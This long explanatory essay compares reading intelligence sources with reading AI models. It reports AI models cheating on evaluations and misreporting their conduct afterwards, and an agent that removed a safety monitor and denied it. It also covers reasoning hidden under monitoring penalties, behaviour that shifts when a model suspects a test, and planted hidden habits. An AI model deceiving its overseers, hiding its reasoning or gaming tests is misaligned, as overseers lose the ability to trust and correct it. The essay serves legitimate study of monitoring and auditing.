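Attention is limited too. The older liars in the blackboard experiment had to follow eight instructions while inventing a story, though they had a rehearsal to help them. A propaganda ministry can assign an official to each instruction, but it has to guess which details the analyst will notice, and a forged detail that nobody notices is wasted. García Landa adds that a very refined deception can backfire against an opponent who reads more simply than the deceiver expects. Such opponents are probably common, since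 the students in Cai and Wang's experiment mostly reasoned only a few steps ahead.

Even two sides with unlimited attention may reach an equilibrium. Suppose an analyst's government sends reinforcements only when the chance of an attack is at least 20%, and governments with no plan to attack want it to waste those troops. Before anyone adapts, missing dates raise the chance enough for the analyst's government to send troops. Bluffing therefore works, and more governments try it.

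Out of 100 situations, 10 involve a plan, and dates go missing in 6 of them. If dates also go missing in 24 of the other 90 (about 27%), then 6 of the 30 situations with missing dates involve a plan, and the chance of an attack when dates are missing is exactly 20%. If bluffing becomes any more common, the chance falls below 20% and the troops stay at home, so a government that loses even a little by bluffing will stop. At the equilibrium, the analyst's government sends troops only some of the time, just often enough that what the other government gains by bluffing makes up for what it loses.

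The likelihood ratio at this point is 2.25, so missing dates are still evidence of a plan. But they no longer help with the decision, because the analyst's government does equally well whether it sends the troops or not. The 50% bluffing rate in the earlier table could last only if bluffing had no downside, if analysts were slow to notice it, or if governments had some other reason to drop the dates.

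### What the analyst can do

An analyst can prefer indices to signals, but good indices are scarce, and a written statement may contain none. Even a lost briefcase may not be an index, since somebody could have left it behind on purpose.

Another option is to vary the questions or the features the analyst scores. The blackboard experiment supports this, since a method the liars had not studied still worked, although less well. Suppose an analyst has tested 20 indicators and picks five at random for each case. If a source has learnt to fake ten of the 20, the chance that all five are among those ten is less than 2%. But the analyst then ignores the other 15 indicators in each case and can't easily compare cases. A new question is harder for a source to prepare for, but nobody knows yet how honest people answer it.

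Messages meant for someone else are often more revealing than messages meant for the analyst, because the source needs the real recipient to act on them. A false order to move a division will move the division, unless the commander knows that it is false. The British could forge Nye's letter without disrupting their own operations because no British commander had to act on it. German analysts might have been more cautious if they had looked for signs of what else Alexander's forces would have been doing had the letter been real.

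Intercepting private messages is difficult and often illegal, and it works best while the source doesn't suspect it. Goffman described governments that withheld information from their own people because they knew the enemy was watching them. The enemy correctly judged these people's ignorance to be genuine. An analyst who reads such people's private messages will find them sincere and still be misled.

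The simplest defence is to keep the criteria secret. The company reports suggest that this can work, because companies avoided the listed words more strongly only after the list was published. A source may still work out the criteria from the analyst's reactions, as the British could when they read German messages about the letters. A company can also watch how its share price responds to different wording. Cao and colleagues note that outsiders can often observe or reconstruct part of the rules such software follows.

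Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the method works. Suedfeld and colleagues published their scale for integrative complexity, so Morrison could test the idea on a much broader set of crises. The results were less impressive. If the scale had been secret, its reputation would have rested on the few crises its inventors selected. An intelligence agency that keeps its criteria secret may go on using a worthless indicator for years, and its staff may have little desire to find out.

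An agency can reduce this problem by letting a few independent researchers test its criteria in confidence, or by publishing criteria that it no longer uses. It can also deposit sealed, dated predictions and open them later. Outsiders could then count how often the agency was right without learning how it reached its judgements. But they could not tell whether a good record came from a sound method or from sources that had not yet adapted to it.

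## What an AI model's answers and written reasoning show about it

A company that avoids the words on an investor's list does so deliberately, but an AI model's wording can change simply because training strengthens whatever earns a good score. A model may therefore make misleading statements about itself without intending to.

### How a model's words arise

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it written by people. From this the model learns, among other things, how people describe their own motives. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to produce a long chain of thought, or *written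 reasoning*, as they work towards an answer.

Suppose a user asks a model whether it would ever cheat on a task, and it answers, "No, I would tell you I was stuck." People often write such sentences, and raters like them, so training will have favoured this answer whether or not the model cheats. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Training doesn't check the answer against what the model does when it is stuck, unless the developer adds that check.

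Some stages of training may shape a model's traits more than others. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of the safety-related traits of Google's Gemini models to initial training and training on example answers, rather than to reinforcement learning. It warns that this may not hold for other models.

Rewarding honesty directly can also backfire. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*, the AI company Anthropic noticed in February 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was adding more and more warnings and caveats, because a reward meant to encourage honesty reinforced them. The model also wrote comments to a "reviewer" on tasks that were not supposed to have one. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier and changed the training. An analyst could have mistaken the caveats for candour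 when the reward had produced them.

A model can also write what looks like a declaration of intent and then not act on it. Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений* describes an OpenAI research model that added stray instructions to its own working summaries 27 times. In one of them, the model wrote that it need not obey corporations or governments. It did not follow this instruction when it continued the task, and OpenAI found no related change in its later behaviour. Taking the sentence as evidence of the model's actual intent would have caused alarm and, as far as anyone can tell, would have been a mistake.

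### Whether there is a stable state to infer

If a model's answers depended mostly on the question's wording, there would be no hidden state behind them to infer. Smolin and Wilder tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) by checking whether a single number, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions.

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. The researchers asked 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision.

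Suppose a model believes there is a 40% chance that a player is the werewolf, and it has to answer three questions. In the first, it is told to vote against the player if the probability is above one third. In the second, it must decide whether to vote against the player, given that missing the werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. In the third, it can take a bet that gains 2 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 if not, which is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. The threshold for voting or betting is one third in all three, so a coherent model would vote against the player both times and take the bet.

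Smolin and Wilder assumed a simple link between the inferred belief, z, and each decision:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. When z was estimated from some of a model's answers and used to predict the others, the predictions for the most capable models put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Just asking these models for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

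Weaker models were less coherent. When the question described the action as a bet, many needed a higher probability before they would act. Smolin and Wilder cite earlier work in which models' stated confidence did not match their actions, or the probabilities they gave broke the rules of probability. Their own results suggest that these failures become less common as models improve.

Even so, a model may not have one fixed belief about a case. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage preceded the answer. An analyst who asks only once will get an answer that depends partly on the reasoning the model happened to write that time.

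The study also concerned beliefs about patients, players and experiments, which a model has no obvious reason to misreport, rather than the model's own dispositions. A model could give coherent answers about kidney disease and still give false ones about whether it cheats.

### Asking a model what it did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, compared models' conduct with their own accounts of it in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). In each task, a model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system, with rules about what it could attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, which AISI defined as breaking a rule or taking a shortcut outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution.

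Five models made 475 attempts each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
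| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

These figures are minimums because AISI used another AI model to find the cheating, and that model may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than ability.

When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was permitted. AISI says the models may have misunderstood the rules, and it does not treat cheating as proof of intent to deceive. The false accounts may therefore be more like the sincere minister's misjudgment of himself than like lies.

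Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs, admits it in half of those, and never confesses to cheating it didn't do. Out of 100 runs, it denies cheating in 95, and 5 of those denials are false. A denial therefore lowers the probability that it cheated from 10% to about 5%, and an admission raises it to 100%. But if a badly designed honesty reward also trained the model to confess in 20% of the runs where it didn't cheat, there would be 18 false confessions and 5 true ones, and a confession would raise the probability only to about 22%.

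AI models also make false denials in ordinary work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI *agent*, a model that carries out tasks in many steps, removed a safety monitor while copying code and later incorrectly claimed that it had not. Reviewers may not notice such errors. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who point out that an agent hands over its code with its own explanation, and that reviewers tend to accept the explanation. Reviewers could reduce this risk by reading the code before the explanation.

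Newer models seem to cheat less. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, described in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took forbidden shortcuts at a rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. The tasks differed from AISI's, so the rates are not directly comparable. If cheating has become rarer, a model's denial of cheating is more likely to be true, even if models that cheat are no more likely to admit it.

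### What written reasoning reveals

A model writes its reasoning to solve a task rather than to describe itself to an analyst, so the reasoning, somewhat like a private letter, often reveals what a direct answer would not. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (early 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the reasoning of another that was writing software. The first model could detect cheating far better this way than by reading only the second model's actions and final output. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later, broader set of tests, also found that reading the reasoning had an advantage over reading actions alone. Longer reasoning was usually easier to interpret. Asking the model follow-up questions, as one would a human witness, and reading the reasoning behind its replies also helped.

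But the reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* when it includes what decided the answer. To test this, they ask a model the same question with and without a hint, and if the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes such an experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers.

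The 25% figure may exaggerate the problem. Exame also describes a reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the steps of an argument without being mentioned in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Leaving out an influence is also less serious than inventing a justification.

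Training can make models mention what influenced their answers. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe prompts that contain a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. After ordinary reinforcement learning, models that had learnt to follow the cue wrote arguments for A and usually didn't mention the professor. Models trained to admit such influences before reinforcement learning almost always mentioned the cue. It is less certain that they would admit to a kind of shortcut the researchers had not thought of.

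In AISI's hacking tests, models often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes at each step, and rarely wrote any for the step that broke the rules. Other models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, so written reasoning against a shortcut is poor evidence that the model avoided it.

Reading the reasoning can make a judgement worse. According to Exame, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give a reason for the difference or the number of records, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have led the model to overlook violations, as the Oxford and SaferAI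 researchers fear happens with people. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

A model's written reasoning can also be wrong about the situation. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* summarises Anthropic's first analysis of several tests in which Claude models acted on real computer systems. The testers had told a model that it had no internet access when it did, and in one case a real website had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic suspected "motivated reasoning", a tendency to interpret contrary evidence to fit the first hypothesis. If a model reasons this way, its text may accurately show what it believed about the situation, but an analyst relying on that text would not learn that real people were affected.

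### How far models control their reasoning

Written reasoning can work as an index in Jervis's sense only if something ties it to how the model reaches its answer. The most plausible tie is that the model needs the text. If it cannot solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, the steps have to appear. This tie weakens if the model can reach the answer without the text, or can change the text at will without making the answer worse.

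Early in 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities measured the first of these abilities. They gave models problems along with instructions about how to reason, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that models followed such instructions in their reasoning 0.1% to 36.1% of the time, with most rates below 10%, and in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* also describes poor control, but gives the highest score for reasoning as 15.4%. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times.

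Control has since improved sharply in OpenAI's models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra for reasoning of roughly 1,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. Astra sometimes wrote much less when researchers told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

This may be a less sudden change across the industry than it appears. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model, and that nobody knew because the test did not exist when Google released it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December results, adds that recent models still struggle to follow such instructions when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only when they were told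 to leave something out, so its results don't show how often they would do so unprompted.

Models have also become better at solving problems without written steps. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. 凤凰网 reports that earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also consider whether to take a shortcut without writing about it, although a mathematics test doesn't show that it does.

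Инк, a Russian business magazine, describes a November 2026 study in which OpenAI attributed the loss of visibility into models' reasoning partly to the models' growing ability and partly to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power. The researchers also found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at avoiding detection. They treat control as an indirect sign of risk, because the ability to change a text does not prove an intention to deceive.

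### Google's accidental penalty

A developer that sees cheating in a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise it, but the penalty can teach the model either to stop cheating or just to stop writing about it. Baker and colleagues' title warns of the second result, which it calls "promoting obfuscation", and Google later found an example in its own records.

In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained this in October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product.

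| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that go with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the model's text | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An analyst who counted words about shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, it took 126 in a similar batch at the end and didn't mention about 46, about four times as many as before. Anyone who read the reasoning could still have seen the other 80.

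The analysis was retrospective, so something else about the training might have caused the change. But in a similar Google run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible. The model did not need to understand that anyone was watching, because training favoured shortcuts it did not mention over ones it discussed openly.

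Other kinds of pressure can have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks with loopholes, and in some runs added a common penalty that stops a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The models trained with the penalty learnt to exploit the loopholes while writing reasoning about solving the task properly. Honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the models had written before, so the penalty favoured it even though it did not target reasoning in particular.

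In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage saying that Google's stated policy is not to train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal. Google thereby gives up an easy way to punish the misconduct it can see, so that misconduct does not become hidden. Thezvi notes that indirect pressure may still be affecting the model's reasoning.

### Whether written reasoning will stay useful

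In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when an AI model reasons in human language, there is a rare chance to check its reasoning for an intention to misbehave. They called this method imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their own decisions would affect it.

There is still a good case that a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing. thezvi reports that Google considers reading its models' reasoning one of its most effective techniques, and that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default. Argon can often hide what it is doing when it has a motive to, but this makes it worse at hard tasks, so its answers on those tasks evidently still depend on its reasoning. Taylor, a researcher at AISI, personally thinks people can usually catch AI systems that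 deliberately do bad things, either from their reasoning or because the systems admit it.

Taylor's view and the July cheating tests are compatible if much of the cheating was not deliberate. A model that mistakes a forbidden action for an allowed one has nothing to confess and no reason to deliberate about it. Written reasoning would then be more useful against deliberate misconduct than against misconduct the model does not recognise.

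The main evidence that the method is eroding is the speed of recent changes. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

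Good safety results become harder to interpret as misconduct becomes harder to detect. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or its misconduct may have been harder to detect. Checking a sample of its finished work by hand would help distinguish these explanations.

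Developers have some choice about how much reasoning models write. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model with longer reasoning could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power. A company that serves millions of requests would need that extra power for each one. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models through their reasoning. It also says that rewarding good reasoning steps directly might one day make models safe enough to justify losing sight of how they reason.

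### Conduct under test

If neither a model's answers nor its written reasoning can be fully trusted, an analyst can put the model in a tempting situation and see what it does. This is harder when the model recognizes that it is probably being evaluated, which is called *test awareness*. The model may write that it suspects a test, or the suspicion may show only in its internal activity.

AI models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, so the model may not have been sure in all of those cases.

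Models can also partly tell tests from real work. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%.

Tests would greatly underestimate misbehavior if a model behaved well only when it suspected a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and in no others. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 test runs, it might misbehave in only the remaining 40, and testers will see about 2 incidents. If it suspects a test in 10% of 1,000 real tasks, users will face about 45 incidents, more than twenty times as many. If the model instead behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicion in 96% of test runs would not distort the results.

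Testers often don't know where a model falls between these extremes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

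The same uncertainty affects the comparison between older and newer models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict good conduct in a test and differ only in what they predict for real use.

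### How a model differs from a human source

An AI model, like a wartime government, may not be a single speaker. Smolin and Wilder ask whether a belief belongs to a model as a whole, to one conversation with it, or to a character it is playing. Both kinds of source also produce some text for an audience and some that is not. A model's written reasoning becomes more like text for an audience once a scoring system rewards it.

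Researchers can run a model again with one fact changed, which nobody could do with the events of April 1943. They can give it the same task 1,000 times with a note that someone will read the transcripts, and 1,000 times without the note. If the model takes 20 shortcuts with the note and 60 without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers have measured the effect of telling the model that someone will read the transcripts. The hint experiments rely on the same kind of comparison. Researchers studying a model can often generate the cases they need to estimate a likelihood ratio, instead of relying on a few past cases as analysts of human sources must.

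Researchers can also ask a model the same question in thousands of variants without earlier attempts affecting its answers, provided it starts each conversation with no record of the previous ones. Police cannot question a suspect this way because they cannot make him forget the camera footage.

More runs do not provide independent evidence, though. If training has taught a model to deny cheating, it will deny it in all of those variants, and the thousandth denial adds almost nothing to the first. Results also go out of date quickly. A baseline for one version may be a poor guide to the next after a jump like the one in control of reasoning between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The ordinary assumptions that help people interpret each other, such as that a man running for a bus wants to catch it, also may not apply to models. Smolin and Wilder caution against assuming that models form beliefs,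 or respond to evidence, as people do.

A model's training text can also include papers about deceptive AI and descriptions of the tests researchers run on models like it, whereas few suspects have studied the research on interviewing. thezvi quotes a line that Gemini 4 Argon wrote while considering a forbidden action: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." The model then wrote an instruction to itself not to take the action.

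On a representational reading, Argon refrained because it expected researchers to find out, so its restraint would not show that it would also refrain where they couldn't. But Argon may instead have written the line because it fits the scene, having been trained on many stories and papers about such scenes. Researchers could try to determine which reading is right by rerunning the task without anything that suggests a study. Starting a new conversation would not be enough, because the model would still have what it learnt about such studies in training.

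## Testing ways of reading AI models against known secrets

George could score the wartime analysts because the Allies had captured German records. No such records exist of an AI model's real aims, so researchers who want to score a detection method train a model to have a particular secret, aim or habit. They confirm that the training worked, then give the model to an auditor, who looks for what was trained in without knowing what it is. A model prepared this way is a *test model*, which researchers also call a model organism.

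### An audit from start to finish

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 test models in *AuditBench* from Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Each model plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden habits. One of these habits is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

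The researchers planted each habit in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the habit, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the habit.

Many of the models then confessed when asked, which would have made the search too easy. So the researchers used another AI system to provoke confessions, rewrote those answers to remove the secret, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these models confessed less often. The researchers then tested every model in 50 situations likely to bring out its habit, and all 56 showed the habit more strongly than ordinary Llama did.

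The auditor was an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the test model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another AI model decided whether any of them described the habit. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

Some tools use only the model's words. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to complete. In assisted versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results.

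Other tools read or change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks these numbers into features that researchers can label with a topic. An *activation oracle* is a second model that describes the activations in ordinary language. *Steering* adds numbers to the activations, for example to push the model towards honesty.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Audits that found the habit |
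|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user messages or text completion, without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user messages | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only words. Tools that worked on activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and less heavily trained against confessing. On the models more heavily trained against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest group was the models trained on conversations and more heavily trained against confessing. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

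Assisted text completion found the habit in more than 80% of audits of the models trained on documents. This may be due more to the training than to the tool, since a model that learnt its habit from documents is likely to reveal it when asked to write one.

The auditor often failed even when its tool had produced good evidence. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When the auditor was given text completion without help, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the audits. Steering towards honesty made models claim to have faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

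Human teams have also played such auditing games. In one cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting its reward system. In another, access to the models' words alone wasn't enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted habit, so its success rates supply only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. Estimating the other would require audits of ordinary models, in which the auditor would also submit ten guesses.

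### When a false statement counts as a lie

Researchers can confirm that a model has a habit by watching what it does. To score a lie detector, though, they need statements they know are lies, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believed it was false. That belief is also a hidden state, which researchers have to infer.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. One reason is that a false answer may be a reflex rather than an attempt to deceive. When an opossum plays dead, it fools predators without thinking about what they believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing something similar. Researchers can test for this by changing the circumstances. A dog that whines to get into the garden, and keeps whining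 when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably just learnt that whining works.

A model that says something false may also be playing a part rather than lying. In one widely used honesty test, the model is given the role of a secret agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story.

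Sometimes the prompt seems to change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. A researcher who knows that the model is Gemini would label its answer a lie, although Gemini may have been sincere.

A model asked about a secret may have no hidden fact to lie about. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model's internal state was too. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, so the model had made no choice that these answers could reveal or misreport. When the prompt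 instead assigned a secret choice, both models gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability.

Chance can also produce a false statement. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks at random among the more likely words. Shkolnikov showed the models a written record and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Where the software's settings allowed the false answer to be picked, about one answer in five was false, even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Asking the same question several times would reveal many of these errors.

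Changing what the listener knows gives stronger evidence of deception. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, each model played a trading system that had used a secret tip and had to report to its manager, Amy. When Amy didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Google's Gemma 4 and 13 points higher in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 than when she did. The models were therefore responding to whether concealment could mislead her. But the effect depended heavily on wording, and shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen when the question was phrased negatively.

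Shkolnikov adds that even this doesn't show that the aim to deceive was the model's own, because the prompt supplied the role and the model's training text contains many deceivers. Most safety work doesn't need so strict a standard, since a model that copied its strategy from a novel can do as much harm as one that invented it. The source of the deception matters more for predicting behaviour, because behaviour that depends on an assigned role may disappear with the role.

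### Confirming knowledge and belief first

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that checks whether a model can answer a question correctly before scoring its honesty. Suppose a shop's policy entitles a customer to a refund on her card. The researchers first show the model the policy and her record and ask neutrally whether she is entitled to the refund. The case counts only if the model answers correctly. The model then acts as the shop's agent, with a private business reason to keep the money but no instruction to lie. In a separate version, the researchers tell it to deny the refund and give a false explanation.

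The test has 112 cases from eight kinds of customer service. In 48 of them the company owes the customer nothing, which checks that the model and the AI judge can recognise a justified refusal. Across 18 models, agents made false claims in about 24–25% of the scored conversations when they had only the incentive, and in about 69% when they had instructions to deceive. The averages hide large differences. These are four of the models' results with a suspicious customer:

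| Model | False claims with an incentive only | False claims when told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

A test in which models were only told to lie would have rated Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as about equally deceptive, although one was far more ready than the other to deceive without being told to. Because of the knowledge check, a false denial is unlikely to be due to ignorance. The check doesn't cover other false claims, such as an invented fee, and it doesn't rule out role-play, because the model is still acting as an imaginary shop's agent.

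Training a model to lie may also change what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven existing families of test models and found limited evidence that the models believed their supposed lies were false. Scores from earlier tests of lie detectors are therefore hard to interpret. When a detector flagged nothing, it may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying.

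Cooney and colleagues at AISI trained 13 test models. One believes that the user is a woman and denies having any information about the user's gender. They kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. Because a model can learn to write such reasoning without believing it, they also set tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use *allée* rather than *allé* when it translates the user's sentence "I went to the bakery" into French.

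The gender models built on Qwen 3.6 behaved as intended in 78% of these tasks, and those built on the older Qwen 3.5 in 60%. They couldn't be expected to reach 100%, because the belief was relevant to the tasks but not always necessary. An earlier test model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time.

This check is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To show that a model secretly believes something, researchers have to catch its lie in at least one setting. A model whose lies researchers could not detect in any setting could never qualify as a test model, so a lie detector's score excludes the models that would be hardest to catch.

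### How well lie detectors work

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The simplest was another AI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the tested model's written reasoning and answer and judged whether the answer was a lie. Two were *probes*, classifiers that learn to recognise patterns in a model's activations. The Apollo probe read activations while the model made the statement. The Did-You-Lie probe read them while the model answered the question "did you lie in the last message?", so it could use a pattern associated with lying even if the model answered no. The fourth detector put 50 unrelated questions to the model and measured how strongly it leaned towards yes or no on each, on the theory that these leanings differ after a lie.

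The researchers first prompted 31 models to lie about trivia. The models ranged from 2 billion to about a trillion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training). All four detectors worked better on more capable models, which is encouraging because those are the most important ones to check.

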